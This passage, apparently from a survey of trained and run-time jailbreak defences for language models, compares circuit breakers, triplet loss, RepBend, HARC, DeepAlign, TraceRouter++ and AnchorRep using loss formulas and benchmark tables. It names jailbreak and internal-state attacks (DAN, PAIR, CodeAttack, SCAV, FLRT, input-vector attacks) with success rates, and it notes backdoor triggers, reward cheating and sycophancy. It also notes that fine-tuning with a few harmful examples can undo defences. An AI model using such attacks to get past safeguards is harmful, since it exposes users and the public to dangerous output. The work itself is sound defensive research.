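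RMU lowered accuracy slightly more on Gemma, and LIRA slightly more on Llama. The Gemma difference means little, because the researchers stopped LIRA once accuracy fell below 38%. They had judged 20 of a sample of 128 test questions to be harmless, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions, and calculated that a model that forgot only the dangerous material would score between about 30 and 37%. Accuracy ended at 37% with LIRA and fell from 58% to 34% with RMU, both within that range.

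RMU also did no more damage than LIRA to ordinary computing knowledge in this test. LIRA's advantage was in the written answers, where it made dangerous ones much less likely. RMU's output also often broke down into strings of repeated words, as one would expect from its random target.

In the second test, Easley and Farquhar taught Gemma about 200 invented authors and then had it forget 20 of them. RMU again lowered accuracy slightly more than LIRA did, by 21.6% against 19.8%, and neither method raised cross-entropy on the authors to be kept. Easley and Farquhar consider this a hard case for their classifier because only their names distinguish the 20 authors from the rest. They also caution that LIRA may only prevent the model from expressing knowledge that it still contains, and that it does not protect against an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

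### Where good partners come from

Even for jailbreaks, a pair is useful only if the model refuses the clean request and complies with the disguised one, so a model that already resists most attacks yields few pairs for training it against the rest. After filtering for this, Irpan and colleagues had between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the original model refused. Shah and colleagues found successful jailbreaks hard to collect in large numbers and used about 100 pairs per model.

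The partner also has to be safe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied ACT and BCT to models they had trained to misbehave. In models that had learned to cheat on tasks, ACT lowered the rate of cheating by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. In models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers, ACT raised the rate of agreement by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, and ACT lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. These sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, so the target often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

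LIRA also takes its targets from the original model, which in a backdoor test is the compromised model. That model answers ordinary questions correctly only because the attacker limited the harm to prompts containing the trigger. If the attacker had also corrupted some ordinary answers, LIRA would train the model to give those corrupted answers when the trigger is present, and the retain loss would preserve them when it is absent.

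## Trained defences that combine a push away with a destination

Circuit breakers only push harmful states away, while LIRA and activation consistency training match each harmful request to a partner. Several defences published since 2025 combine a push with a destination. The destinations range from the average of the harmful states themselves to the model's state when it answers a harmless version of the request. In a few cases researchers also removed or replaced the destination while keeping the rest of the method, which is the most direct test of what the destination contributes.

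### Circuit breakers as half of a contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar inputs close together in its internal space and dissimilar inputs far apart. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, showed that the circuit-breaker loss has the same form as an early contrastive loss from 2006:

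L = ½(1 − Y)‖x₁ − x₂‖² + ½Y max(0, m − d(x₁, x₂)).

The contrastive loss pulls pairs with Y = 0 together and pushes pairs with Y = 1 apart until their distance d reaches the margin m. Let x₁ and x₂ be the original and new states for the same text, with Y = 1 for harmful text, d equal to 1 minus their cosine similarity, and m = 1. The loss then keeps benign states where they were, and the term for harmful text becomes max(0, cosine), which is the rerouting loss apart from a constant.

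Because this loss compares each state only with its own original, it does nothing to separate new harmful states from benign ones or to bring new harmful states together. Simko and colleagues wanted both. Separation should help the model tell the two kinds of text apart, and harmful states that resemble each other should leave it unable to give detailed answers to particular requests. They therefore used a triplet loss, which makes a state closer to a "positive" example than to a "negative" one by at least a margin:

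L_harmful = max(0, d(h′_h, c) − d(h′_h, h_h) + 1500),
L_benign = max(0, d(h′_b, h_b) − d(h′_b, c) + 500).

Here h_h and h_b are the original harmful and benign states, h′_h and h′_b are the new ones, and c is the mean of the new harmful states in the batch. The distance d combines Euclidean and cosine distance. A further KL term keeps the model's outputs on benign text close to those of the original model.

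The destination is c, which shifts as training moves the harmful states. Nothing constrains c to match a refusal state or any other state the model normally uses. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the Euclidean part must supply nearly all of the margin of 1,500, which presumably moves the harmful states far from their old positions. Simko and colleagues hoped that the clustering would encourage uniform replies such as refusals, but they warn that a benign request mistaken for a harmful one may produce incoherent text.

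Training used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign conversations. Because the model already refuses most plain harmful requests, one version also searched for harmful states that such requests do not produce. To find them, it inserted a small linear module at a random layer and trained the module to make the model write harmful replies. These states made up 30% of the harmful training states.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the attacks. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger variant of GCG. The input-vector attack counts as successful on a request if any of six attempts worked.

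| Defence | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Input vectors | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 40.0 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 75.4 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 63.6 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 0.0 | 6.3 | 39.0 | 60.3 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Triplet loss with search | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 44.6 |

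The triplet loss resisted attacks better than circuit breakers and lowered scores on these tests by at most about two points. The size of its lead depends on the judge. HarmBench's classifier often counts a reply as harmful if it opens with compliance and then turns into gibberish. With this classifier, input-vector attacks had a success rate of 66% against the triplet loss and 76% against the version with the search. Circuit breakers left the GSM8K score unchanged, which supports the suspicion that the drop to 42.8 reported by Xie and colleagues was a copying error.

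Simko and colleagues then trained versions with fewer loss terms. With neither the cluster target nor the separation from benign states, the loss is close to that of circuit breakers, and the input-vector attack succeeded on 9 of 41 requests. Adding the cluster target cut this to 3, and adding the separation as well gave 5. MMLU scores for the three versions differed by 0.2 points and GSM8K scores by 1 point. Giving harmful states a destination therefore seems to have improved protection without measurably reducing competence, although the counts are small and the destination was not a safe state.

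The method was less effective on Mistral-7B, where the input-vector attack still succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 41% against circuit breakers. The model's benchmark scores barely changed. Simko and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

### RepBend's four terms

RepBend, short for Representation Bending, is a 2025 method from Yousefpour and colleagues. Chua and colleagues, who reimplemented it for comparison with their own method, give its loss as

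L = ½‖v_s‖² − α‖v_u‖² − β cos(A_u) + γ KL.

The vector v_s is the change in the model's activations on safe text, and the first term keeps that change small. The vector v_u is the change on unsafe text, and the minus sign means the second term encourages a larger change. The third term encourages the activations in a set A_u to be similar to one another, and the fourth keeps output probabilities close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues set α, β and γ to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3.

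Accounts of the third term differ. Chua and colleagues call it a pull toward refusal, whereas Simko and colleagues describe it as making harmful states resemble one another. If n states are scaled to length 1 and μ is their mean, the average cosine between pairs is

(n‖μ‖² − 1)/(n − 1).

This reaches 1 whenever all the states point in the same direction, whatever that direction is. On the second account, RepBend's destination is any direction that the harmful states come to share. The term would pull toward refusal only if A_u also contained refusal states.

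The push in the second term has no limit. Doubling the distance from the old states quadruples the reward, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely and the developer has to choose when to stop training. The margin in the triplet loss removes this problem. The unlimited push may also explain why the released RepBend version of Llama 3 lost 26 points on GSM8K, with some solutions turning into repeated word fragments halfway through. The released Mistral version lost nothing on the same benchmark, so the damage is not inevitable.

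### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

Chua and colleagues based HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) on the finding that different jailbreaks suppress different signals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the DAN jailbreak, which assigns the model a persona without rules, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness direction active. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness, and CodeAttack suppressed both. Once the model had begun a harmful reply to DAN or PAIR, its states indicated harmfulness again, but too late to change the reply.

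HARC trains the two directions to activate together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's states and the harmfulness and refusal directions. The losses are

harmful text: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref),
harmless text: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref).

The method applies these losses to the prompt and to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model on written refusals and uses a heavily weighted KL term to preserve its answers to harmless requests. The directions come from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The main training data are the circuit-breaker requests paired with refusals, and ordinary UltraChat conversations.

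Training moves harmful text into a region where both cosines are at least 0.5. It pushes harmless text out of that region, which should reduce over-refusal. Chua and colleagues argue that the model stays competent because the losses act only within the plane of the two directions. The target is more disruptive than this suggests, because if the directions are orthogonal, a reply state with a cosine of 0.5 to each has half its squared length in that plane, leaving proportionally less for everything else the state encodes.

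In an ablation, adding the coupling to refusal training with the KL term reduced the harmfulness of replies, averaged over three jailbreaks, from 23.3 to 12.0 out of 100 on Llama and from 40.0 to 17.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 6.5% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% on Qwen. MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by less than 1 point. The baseline had no internal target, so the ablation does not show that this target is better than another.

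### Circuit breakers and RepBend retrained

For their main comparison, Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers and RepBend on the same two models. A judge rated replies to four jailbreaks from 1 to 5. The table rescales the average rating to 0 to 100, so this score is not the share of attacks that succeeded. The other columns are percentages, except MT-Bench, which is also a score out of 100.

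| Model and defence | Harmfulness | XSTest refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 43.0 | 10.9 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 52.1 | 75.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 69.8 | 74.8 | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 51.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 63.2 | 9.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
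| Circuit breakers | 50.9 | 5.7 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 79.1 |
| RepBend | 1.9 | 100.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 51.0 | 82.6 |

On Llama, circuit breakers nearly matched HARC in both protection and competence. On Qwen they achieved little, even after the researchers raised the number of steps from 150 to 500, quadrupled the batch size, strengthened the loss and tried two pairs of layers. Assogba and colleagues had retrained circuit breakers on the same models and found the opposite pattern, with a large gain in safety on Qwen2.5-7B and a small one on Llama-3.1-8B. A weak result from retrained circuit breakers is therefore little evidence about the method itself. The results may differ partly because Chua and colleagues took their harmful text for circuit breakers from WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic jailbreaks, instead of using the set that Zou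 and colleagues had built.

After RepBend training, Qwen refused every harmless prompt, if empty or evasive replies count as refusals, and followed almost no instructions on IFEval. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed, perhaps because those prompts begin with worked examples and look less like conversation. Chua and colleagues rewrote RepBend's training code because the released script did not run with their software, so some of the damage may come from their rewrite.

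CodeAttack remained the hardest jailbreak for HARC, which lowered the harmfulness score on Llama only from 35 to 29. This may be because training included few or no requests disguised as code. The researchers argue instead that states orthogonal to both directions give the coupling loss almost no gradient, but this is less likely because the gradient of a cosine is largest when the vectors are orthogonal. HARC scaled to Llama-3.1-70B, where it cut average harmfulness from 61.8 to 6.4 with little change in competence. An attacker with the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

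### Answering a nearby harmless question

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, chose a destination closer to a matched benign request. Their method, DeepAlign, trains a model to recover after it has already started a harmful reply, and to do so by giving a relevant harmless answer instead of a refusal. The researchers took harmful requests and replies from the circuit-breaker training set and prepared each example as follows:

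1. A model rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one, keeping the wording as close as possible, and the model to be trained answers it. A safety classifier, WildGuard, removes any pair that is still harmful.
2. The original model reads the harmless request and its answer. Its last-layer states are h_safe.
3. The original model then reads the harmful request, the opening of the harmful reply and the rest of the safe answer. Its states are h_bad.
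4. The model being trained reads the same mixed text, giving h_new.

The detoxify loss is

L = −α cos(h_new, h_safe − h_bad) − β cos(h_new, h_safe − h_bad),

where the first term covers the last few tokens of the harmful opening and the second covers the safe answer. A retain loss keeps states on the harmless conversation close to the original.

The reference is a real safe state, but the target is that state minus a harmful one. In the earlier example, the harmful state is (10, 2) and its benign counterpart is (10, −2), so the target is (0, −4). The benign state has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with this target, while (0, −4) or any longer vector in the same direction scores 1. As with circuit breakers, training can lower the loss by removing the 10 that both states share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the target may not correspond to a meaningful state, and they suspect this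 is why about 0.5% of replies contain nonsense.

On Llama-3-8B, DeepAlign cut CodeAttack's success rate from 89.8% to 0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 45.2%. DeepAlign also resisted two attacks that exploit the model's internal states. SCAV shifts activations across the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. DeepAlign cut its success rate from 66.9% to 7.9%, while circuit breakers cut it to 59.2%. FLRT searches for a prompt that gives the model the same internal states as a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. DeepAlign cut its success rate from 94.6% to 6.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 81.0%.

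Competence hardly changed, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies with those of a GPT-4 model, falling from 30.1% to 29.6%. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 11.9% to 10.1%, whereas circuit breakers raised them to 53.7%. Using a target based on helpful answers apparently avoided the over-refusal that circuit breakers cause on prompts close to harmful subjects.

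Zhang and colleagues also compared training runs that differed only in the target. The table shows attack success in percent, with FLRT tested on 100 requests.

| Target for the new state | CodeAttack | SCAV | FLRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe minus harmful state (full method) | 0 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Safe state alone | 53.5 | 8.8 | 92 |
| Away from the harmful state alone | 13.3 | 72.1 | 80 |
| Refusal state minus harmful state | 0 | 63.1 | 76 |

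Neither the push nor the safe state was enough by itself. Cosine similarity may explain why the safe state failed against FLRT. In the example, the harmful state already has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its benign counterpart, so training gains little by moving it the rest of the way. Subtracting the harmful state removes what the two share and concentrates the loss on what differs. The full target may therefore have worked better because it pushed harder as well as because it set a better destination.

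Replacing the helpful answer with a refusal left the model vulnerable to SCAV and FLRT. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals depend on a single direction that an attacker can manipulate, while relevant answers vary more. An experiment with ordinary fine-tuning supports this. CodeAttack succeeded 87.7% of the time against a model trained only on refusals, compared with 63.8% against one trained on relevant safe answers. For SCAV, the rates were 15.4% and 7.7%.

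Of the experiments in these papers, this one comes closest to testing the destination directly, but it includes no competence scores for the alternative targets. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model is still competent. When the researchers removed the retain loss, all three attacks failed completely, but the model wrote nonsense and won none of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

### Transport in place of suppression

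*TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits selected activations at run time. It first looks for the layer where attention begins to respond to harmful wording. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split an activation into a few active features, to find features that are more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. It sets the corresponding activations to zero to find which later activations depend on them, and the two groups together form a "pathway".

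For each selected coordinate, the method matches unsafe values to safe ones by rank, as Linear-AcT does, but without fitting a straight line through the pairs. A value at the 90th percentile for unsafe inputs becomes the value at the 90th percentile for safe inputs. The method uses activations on both kinds of input, and its destination is the distribution of safe values. After the edit, each coordinate is distributed almost exactly as on safe inputs, with a mismatch of 0.1%, but the mismatch in how the coordinates vary together is 33%, so the edited states can still be unlike real safe ones.

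Shi and colleagues compared transport with a "hard" intervention and with adding a steering vector, keeping the pathways the same and changing only the edit. They tested a language model, a model that also accepts images (LLaVA) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). They measured competence with a short version of MMLU, CLIP scores for how well images match their prompts, and a multiple-choice test about images.

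| Edit | Llama-3-8B: attack success / MMLU | LLaVA-1.5-7B: attack success / accuracy | Stable Diffusion 1.4: unsafe images / CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 / 71.5 | 51.0 / 47.5 | 17.8 / 31.3 |
| Hard intervention | 25.8 / 71.4 | 22.6 / 47.8 | 3.7 / 30.7 |
| Steering vector | 2.6 / 70.5 | 4.3 / 45.6 | 27.8 / 30.5 |
| Transport | 0.5 / 71.1 | 0.6 / 47.4 | 0.7 / 31.1 |

In the image generator, transport gave the best protection and did the least damage. It also had the lowest FID, a measure of how far ordinary images had drifted, at 8.6 compared with 19.1 for the hard intervention and 16.2 for steering. In the two language models, the hard intervention preserved accuracy slightly better but stopped far fewer attacks. Transport stopped more attacks than steering and preserved accuracy better, although its lead on MMLU was only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs.

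The hard intervention may be a weak baseline. The earlier TraceRouter, which Shi and colleagues set out to improve by replacing suppression with transport, had already cut average attack success on Llama-3 to 0.8%, with an MMLU score of 70.7. Transport lowered attack success by another 0.3 points and raised MMLU by 0.4 points. On Mistral-7B, the improvements were 1.0 and 0.6 points. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell only slightly, from 3.6% to 3.5% on Llama-3 and from 2.8% to 2.3% on Mistral.

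It is also uncertain whether these pathways carry harm in language models. Suppressing them in Llama-3 slightly raised attack success, from 36.8% to 38.6%, and amplifying them lowered it to 24.2%, so they probably contribute to refusal. The choice of pathways still mattered, since the same transport applied to random pathways left attack success at 37.2%.

### A defence built on repulsion

The strongest case for pushing away comes from *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), a defence meant to stop attackers from developing a jailbreak on one open model and using it on another. Among related models, such attacks transferred more often when the models represented harmful prompts similarly. AnchorRep therefore pushes a model's states on harmful prompts away from those of a different, frozen model, called the anchor.

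The two models may have activations of different sizes, so the method compares the relationships between states instead of the states themselves. For a batch of prompts, it builds a table for each model showing how similar the states are for every pair of prompts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is near 1 when the two tables agree and near 0 when they do not. Shifting or rotating all the states together leaves CKA unchanged, so lowering it rearranges the states for harmful prompts relative to each other but does not determine where they end up.

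This repulsion alone brought attack success close to zero, but at the strength required it also garbled harmless replies. Wertheizer and colleagues added a loss that pulls harmful states toward a refusal direction, because repulsion doesn't determine where those states end up. They also penalised changes to the original states, especially on benign text, and to output probabilities on benign and borderline prompts. For models that refuse poorly, they added training on written refusals. Removing any of these components upset the balance between safety and usefulness.

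The complete method needs only 30 harmful prompts, 500 ordinary passages and 200 borderline requests. Across five models, it cut the success rate of transferred GCG attacks to at most 1.1%; Mistral's rate had been 36%. It garbled no replies to harmless OR-Bench prompts and raised refusals of those prompts by at most 7.7 points. On the same prompts, circuit breakers garbled 77% of Llama-3's replies and 22% of Mistral's. The triplet loss garbled 34% of Mistral's replies and raised refusals by 17.6 points. This damage had not appeared in the benchmarks of Simko and colleagues.

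Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that only AnchorRep met their standard for a usable defence. But that standard allowed refusals to rise by up to 8 points, slightly more than in AnchorRep's worst result. On a separate over-refusal test, the Vicuna model's refusals rose by 12.8 points.

AnchorRep shows that a model can be pushed strongly away from harmful states and still reply fluently to harmless requests. The version without a destination failed, so the results don't show that the push works alone. They also don't establish that the refusal target restored fluency, because the losses that hold benign states and outputs in place address that problem more directly.

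Protection was weaker when attackers targeted the defended model directly. AnchorRep lowered attack success in 21 of 25 attack-model combinations and raised it in none, but attacks on the input vectors still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models. TAP, an attack that rephrases a request in ordinary language, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-3 with the defence and 50% without it.

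## How the loss of competence is measured

Papers on these edits often conclude that a model kept its capabilities, but they measure this in different ways. Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers lowered scores on MT-Bench and a set of standard benchmarks by less than 1%. Dang and colleagues used MMLU to check general ability after unlearning. Li and colleagues, who tested trait vectors, counted how many harmless requests the steered model refused. *Centered Ablation* (2026), a study of refusal removal, compared 100 of the edited model's harmless answers with the unedited model's. It counted an answer as rewritten if the text similarity fell below 0.5, but most rewritten answers did not show a loss of competence.

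A model can know the answer to a harmless question but refuse to give it, or answer just as well in different words, so the measured loss of competence depends on how competence is defined. A fair comparison between steering away from a harmful state and steering toward a safe counterpart must use the same definition for both, and the two edits must suppress the harm equally well. Scores from separate papers rarely meet either condition.

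### PatchBench

In October 2026, Canesse and colleagues released PatchBench, which tests whether repairing one jailbreak makes a model refuse similar harmless requests. They gave 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and, for each model, kept 50 cases where the model gave usable harmful help. A language model then wrote 29 variations of each case. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five keep the structure of the request but give it a harmless aim, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. Refusing any of the ten harmless variations counts as collateral damage.

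The table below compares four steering methods, all of which push the model toward refusal. AST adds the same refusal vector on every input. CAST adds that vector at the same strength, but only when a test on the activations classifies the request as harmful. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary the strength with the input. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, the percentage of similar but harmless prompts not refused, and the change in MMLU in points.

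| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 / 0.0 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 0.0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 0.0 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.6 | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.2 | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.2 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.1 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.5 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.9 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.0 |
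| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / −4.9 | 73.2 / 95.8 / −10.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 / −2.5 | 65.8 / 94.8 / −10.2 |

The clearest case is CAST on Llama, which lost 0.07 points on MMLU but 26.3 points on harmless neighbours. This is probably because CAST changes the activations only when its test finds something harmful. Exam questions that don't trigger the test get exactly the same answers as before, but harmless questions about weapons or hacking are much more likely to trigger it.

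AdaSteer's results on Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. The model answered 97.9% of harmless requests in the original AdaSteer experiments but 65.3% in those of Canesse and colleagues. They also refitted the method on their own data, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop.

Small gaps between methods on a single model are not very reliable. When the researchers had GPT-4o write the variations instead of Mistral Large, the ranking averaged over the four models stayed the same. But on Llama, CAST fell from 70.8 to 60.6 and AdaSteer rose from 65.3 to 70.4, reversing their order. The classifier that detected refusals agreed with human raters 92.6% of the time and missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, so the true collateral damage is probably a little higher than measured.

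The four methods PatchBench compares all aim at refusal, so it does not test whether aiming at a different behavior would have done less damage to the model's competence.

### Two versions of one defence

Results can also depend on which copy of a model researchers test. Wertheizer and colleagues ran MT-Bench on the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues released, and on a version they trained themselves from the published recipe. The base model scored 6.44, the released model scored 0.76 higher, and the retrained one scored 0.18 lower.

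In 120 of its 160 replies, the released model carried on past the end of its answer and invented further turns of conversation. It hit the length limit in 140 replies, compared with 36 for the base model. It had not become more helpful, but the judge, Llama-3 8B itself, apparently scored the extra length as thoroughness. On one coding question, the two models began with identical code. The base model's reply scored 5 out of 10, while the released model's reply, which added several invented turns that mostly agreed with the answer, scored 9.

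Wertheizer and colleagues trace this to a setting in the released files that uses the end-of-text marker as the stop signal instead of the end-of-turn marker. If training used that setting, the model may never have learned to stop after its own turn. They did not test this directly, for instance by cutting each reply at the first invented turn and rescoring it. Zou and colleagues had measured a drop of 0.05 on the same benchmark, so their judge or generation settings may have kept the fault from affecting the score.

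The two copies differ by 0.94 points, far more than the drop that Zou and colleagues reported. The retrained model's drop of 0.18 could easily be due to chance, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Retraining produced an even larger discrepancy for the triplet loss on Mistral. Simko and colleagues had found that the triplet loss barely changed the model's benchmark scores, but in the comparison by Wertheizer and colleagues it lowered the model's MMLU score by 32.3 points.

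### Choices that can reverse a ranking

The accuracy losses of two methods are hard to compare unless both stop attacks equally well. Suppose one edit cuts attack success to 12% and loses 1 point of accuracy, while another cuts it to 4% and loses 4 points. If the developer strengthened the first until it also reached 4%, it might lose 6 points. PatchBench runs each method at one chosen strength, so its rankings don't account for this. On the four smaller models, AST refused more harmful requests than AlphaSteer but also more harmless ones. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST refused fewer of both. It refused 62.5% of harmful prompts against AlphaSteer's 79.7%, and 5.5% of harmless neighbours against 25.2%. Llama-3.1-8B allows a fairer comparison, because the two methods were within a point of each other on harmful prompts. AST refused 26 points more of the harmless ones,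 which is good evidence that it is less selective in that model.

Strength matters just as much when researchers remove refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that results depend on a layer and strength chosen by hand, and that tools differ widely in how much capability they preserve. Makarov's comparison of steering maps at matched toxicity is one of the few comparisons that deal with this problem.

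Comparing two edits at equal attack success is not enough if both have driven it to nearly zero, because the rate no longer measures how much further one edit pushes than the other. Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep on Mistral with four different weights on the repulsion loss, and attack success was between 0 and 2% each time. Yet refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose by 4.1 to 76.4 points depending on the weight, and MT-Bench scores fell by 0.05 to 2.34. Researchers also give their own method an advantage when they tune it for each model but run a rival with its published settings.

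The ranking of methods can also reverse with the subject of the test questions. On Gemma-3-4B, AlphaSteer preserved the largest number of harmless neighbours (harmless questions close to harmful subjects), followed by AdaSteer and CAST. On MMLU the order was reversed, with CAST first and AlphaSteer last. AlphaSteer may have done badly on MMLU because it used chat-style prompts to learn which states to protect, and these look little like a list of worked exam questions. The neighbours matter more for a chatbot used by nurses or security staff, who ask many such questions.

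General knowledge needs a separate test because a model can score well on over-refusal benchmarks even when its knowledge has declined. In one trial without the loss terms that protect output probabilities, a version of AnchorRep on Mistral refused only 6.0% of XSTest prompts and 6.7% of OR-Bench prompts, but its MMLU score fell from 62.5 to 41.2.

Most scoring schemes have no category for incoherent replies, so they can misjudge a model that produces them. PatchBench records only whether a reply is a refusal. Unless its classifier misclassifies gibberish as refusal, a model that answered everything with gibberish would appear to comply with every request, harmful or harmless, and would score the same as a model with no safeguards. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem for their circuit-breaker models by counting incoherent replies to harmless requests as refusals.

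When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3, refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by 48.6 points, the best result of the five defences they compared. But the model also garbled about three-quarters of its replies to those prompts, the worst result of the five. Many refusals had evidently become gibberish, which looks like an improvement if only refusals are counted. MT-Bench scores, which are based on more ordinary questions, barely reflected the damage.

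On harmful requests, gibberish can raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the judge. Two classifiers gave very different rates for Simko and colleagues' triplet model. Fluent replies can also mislead a judge. Models trained with AnchorRep sometimes seemed to comply but produced nothing usable. Asked to design a machine that hacks minds, one advertised a fictional "Cerebro-Reader 3000". Automated judges marked such replies as harmful, and the researchers overruled the label after reading them. Readers can see how much of a result depends on incomprehensible replies when these are counted separately. Li and colleagues gave their judge a separate label for them, and *Centered Ablation* reports attack success with and without them, along with the share of outputs that collapse.

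Multiple-choice tests miss a good deal of damage because the model only has to rank a few letters. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises each of the other three to 0.2, the score does not change, but a model that unsure of each word would soon go wrong in a long answer. *Centered Ablation* found that none of the edits it tested affected tests with constrained answers, although some rewrote harmless free-text answers. The retrained circuit-breaker model that garbled most of its OR-Bench replies lost only 1.6 points on MMLU.

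The losses after refusal ablation suggest that reasoning models may be affected most. Neither PatchBench nor the AnchorRep comparison includes a task that requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a method that ranks first in either could rank lower on a long proof or program.

### Changing only the target

To isolate the effect of the target state, researchers could train several copies of one model with the same data, layers, trainable parameters and retain loss, and vary only the target toward which harmful states are steered. The target could be a state orthogonal to the original one, a random vector, the model's state when it refuses, or its state on a matched benign request.

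Some less obvious differences would also need to be removed:

- **Benign partners.** If only one copy trains on the matched benign requests, it gets extra practice on harmless text near the harmful subject. Every copy should therefore have these requests in its retain set.
- **Length.** The developers of RMU found that lengthening the activations mattered more than the direction, so the targets should be equally long.
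- **Loss function.** A cosine loss and a squared distance push with different force. The orthogonal target could be a specific vector at right angles to the old state, so that all copies can use the same loss.

Keeping the data fixed matters because the choice of prompts can determine the result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a finding by Petrov that harmless prompts matched by topic to the harmful ones produced no working refusal direction.

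The researchers would then train each copy at several strengths and compare competence at the same attack success rate, say 10%, where a stronger push still makes a visible difference. They would need to optimise the attacks against each copy separately, since an attack built for one might fail on another for unrelated reasons. To measure competence, they would ask harmless questions close to the harmful subject, sort the replies into usable answers, refusals and nonsense, and add some long written tasks. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

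Dang and colleagues' unlearning experiments come closest to this design, because they compared random and concept vectors as targets with the same data and the same form of retain loss. Two of their experiments on Mistral-7B happened to produce almost the same amount of forgetting. The unedited model scored 55.7 on WMDP, where guessing scores 25, and 59.6 on MMLU.

| Experiment | WMDP: random / concept | MMLU: random / concept |
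|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 25.5 / 25.0 | 53.6 / 53.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 25.5 / 25.8 | 55.9 / 54.5 |

The concept vectors did slightly worse on MMLU, by 0.6 and 1.4 points. But the two runs with random vectors differed from each other by 2.3 points on MMLU, despite ending with the same WMDP score. That difference may come from the vectors drawn or from other settings, but it is larger than the effect of changing the target's meaning. All four models were also close to guessing on WMDP, where equal scores can hide differences in the strength of unlearning, and MMLU was the only test of general ability. Most importantly, neither kind of target is a safe counterpart. ReVa, a 2026 variant of RMU that uses a refusal vector as its target, would be a natural addition to the comparison.

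The closest comparison among jailbreak defences is by Zhang and colleagues, who compared four targets for DeepAlign, one of them a safe state. They reported competence scores only for the full method, so testing the other three models on harmless requests would provide much of the missing evidence.
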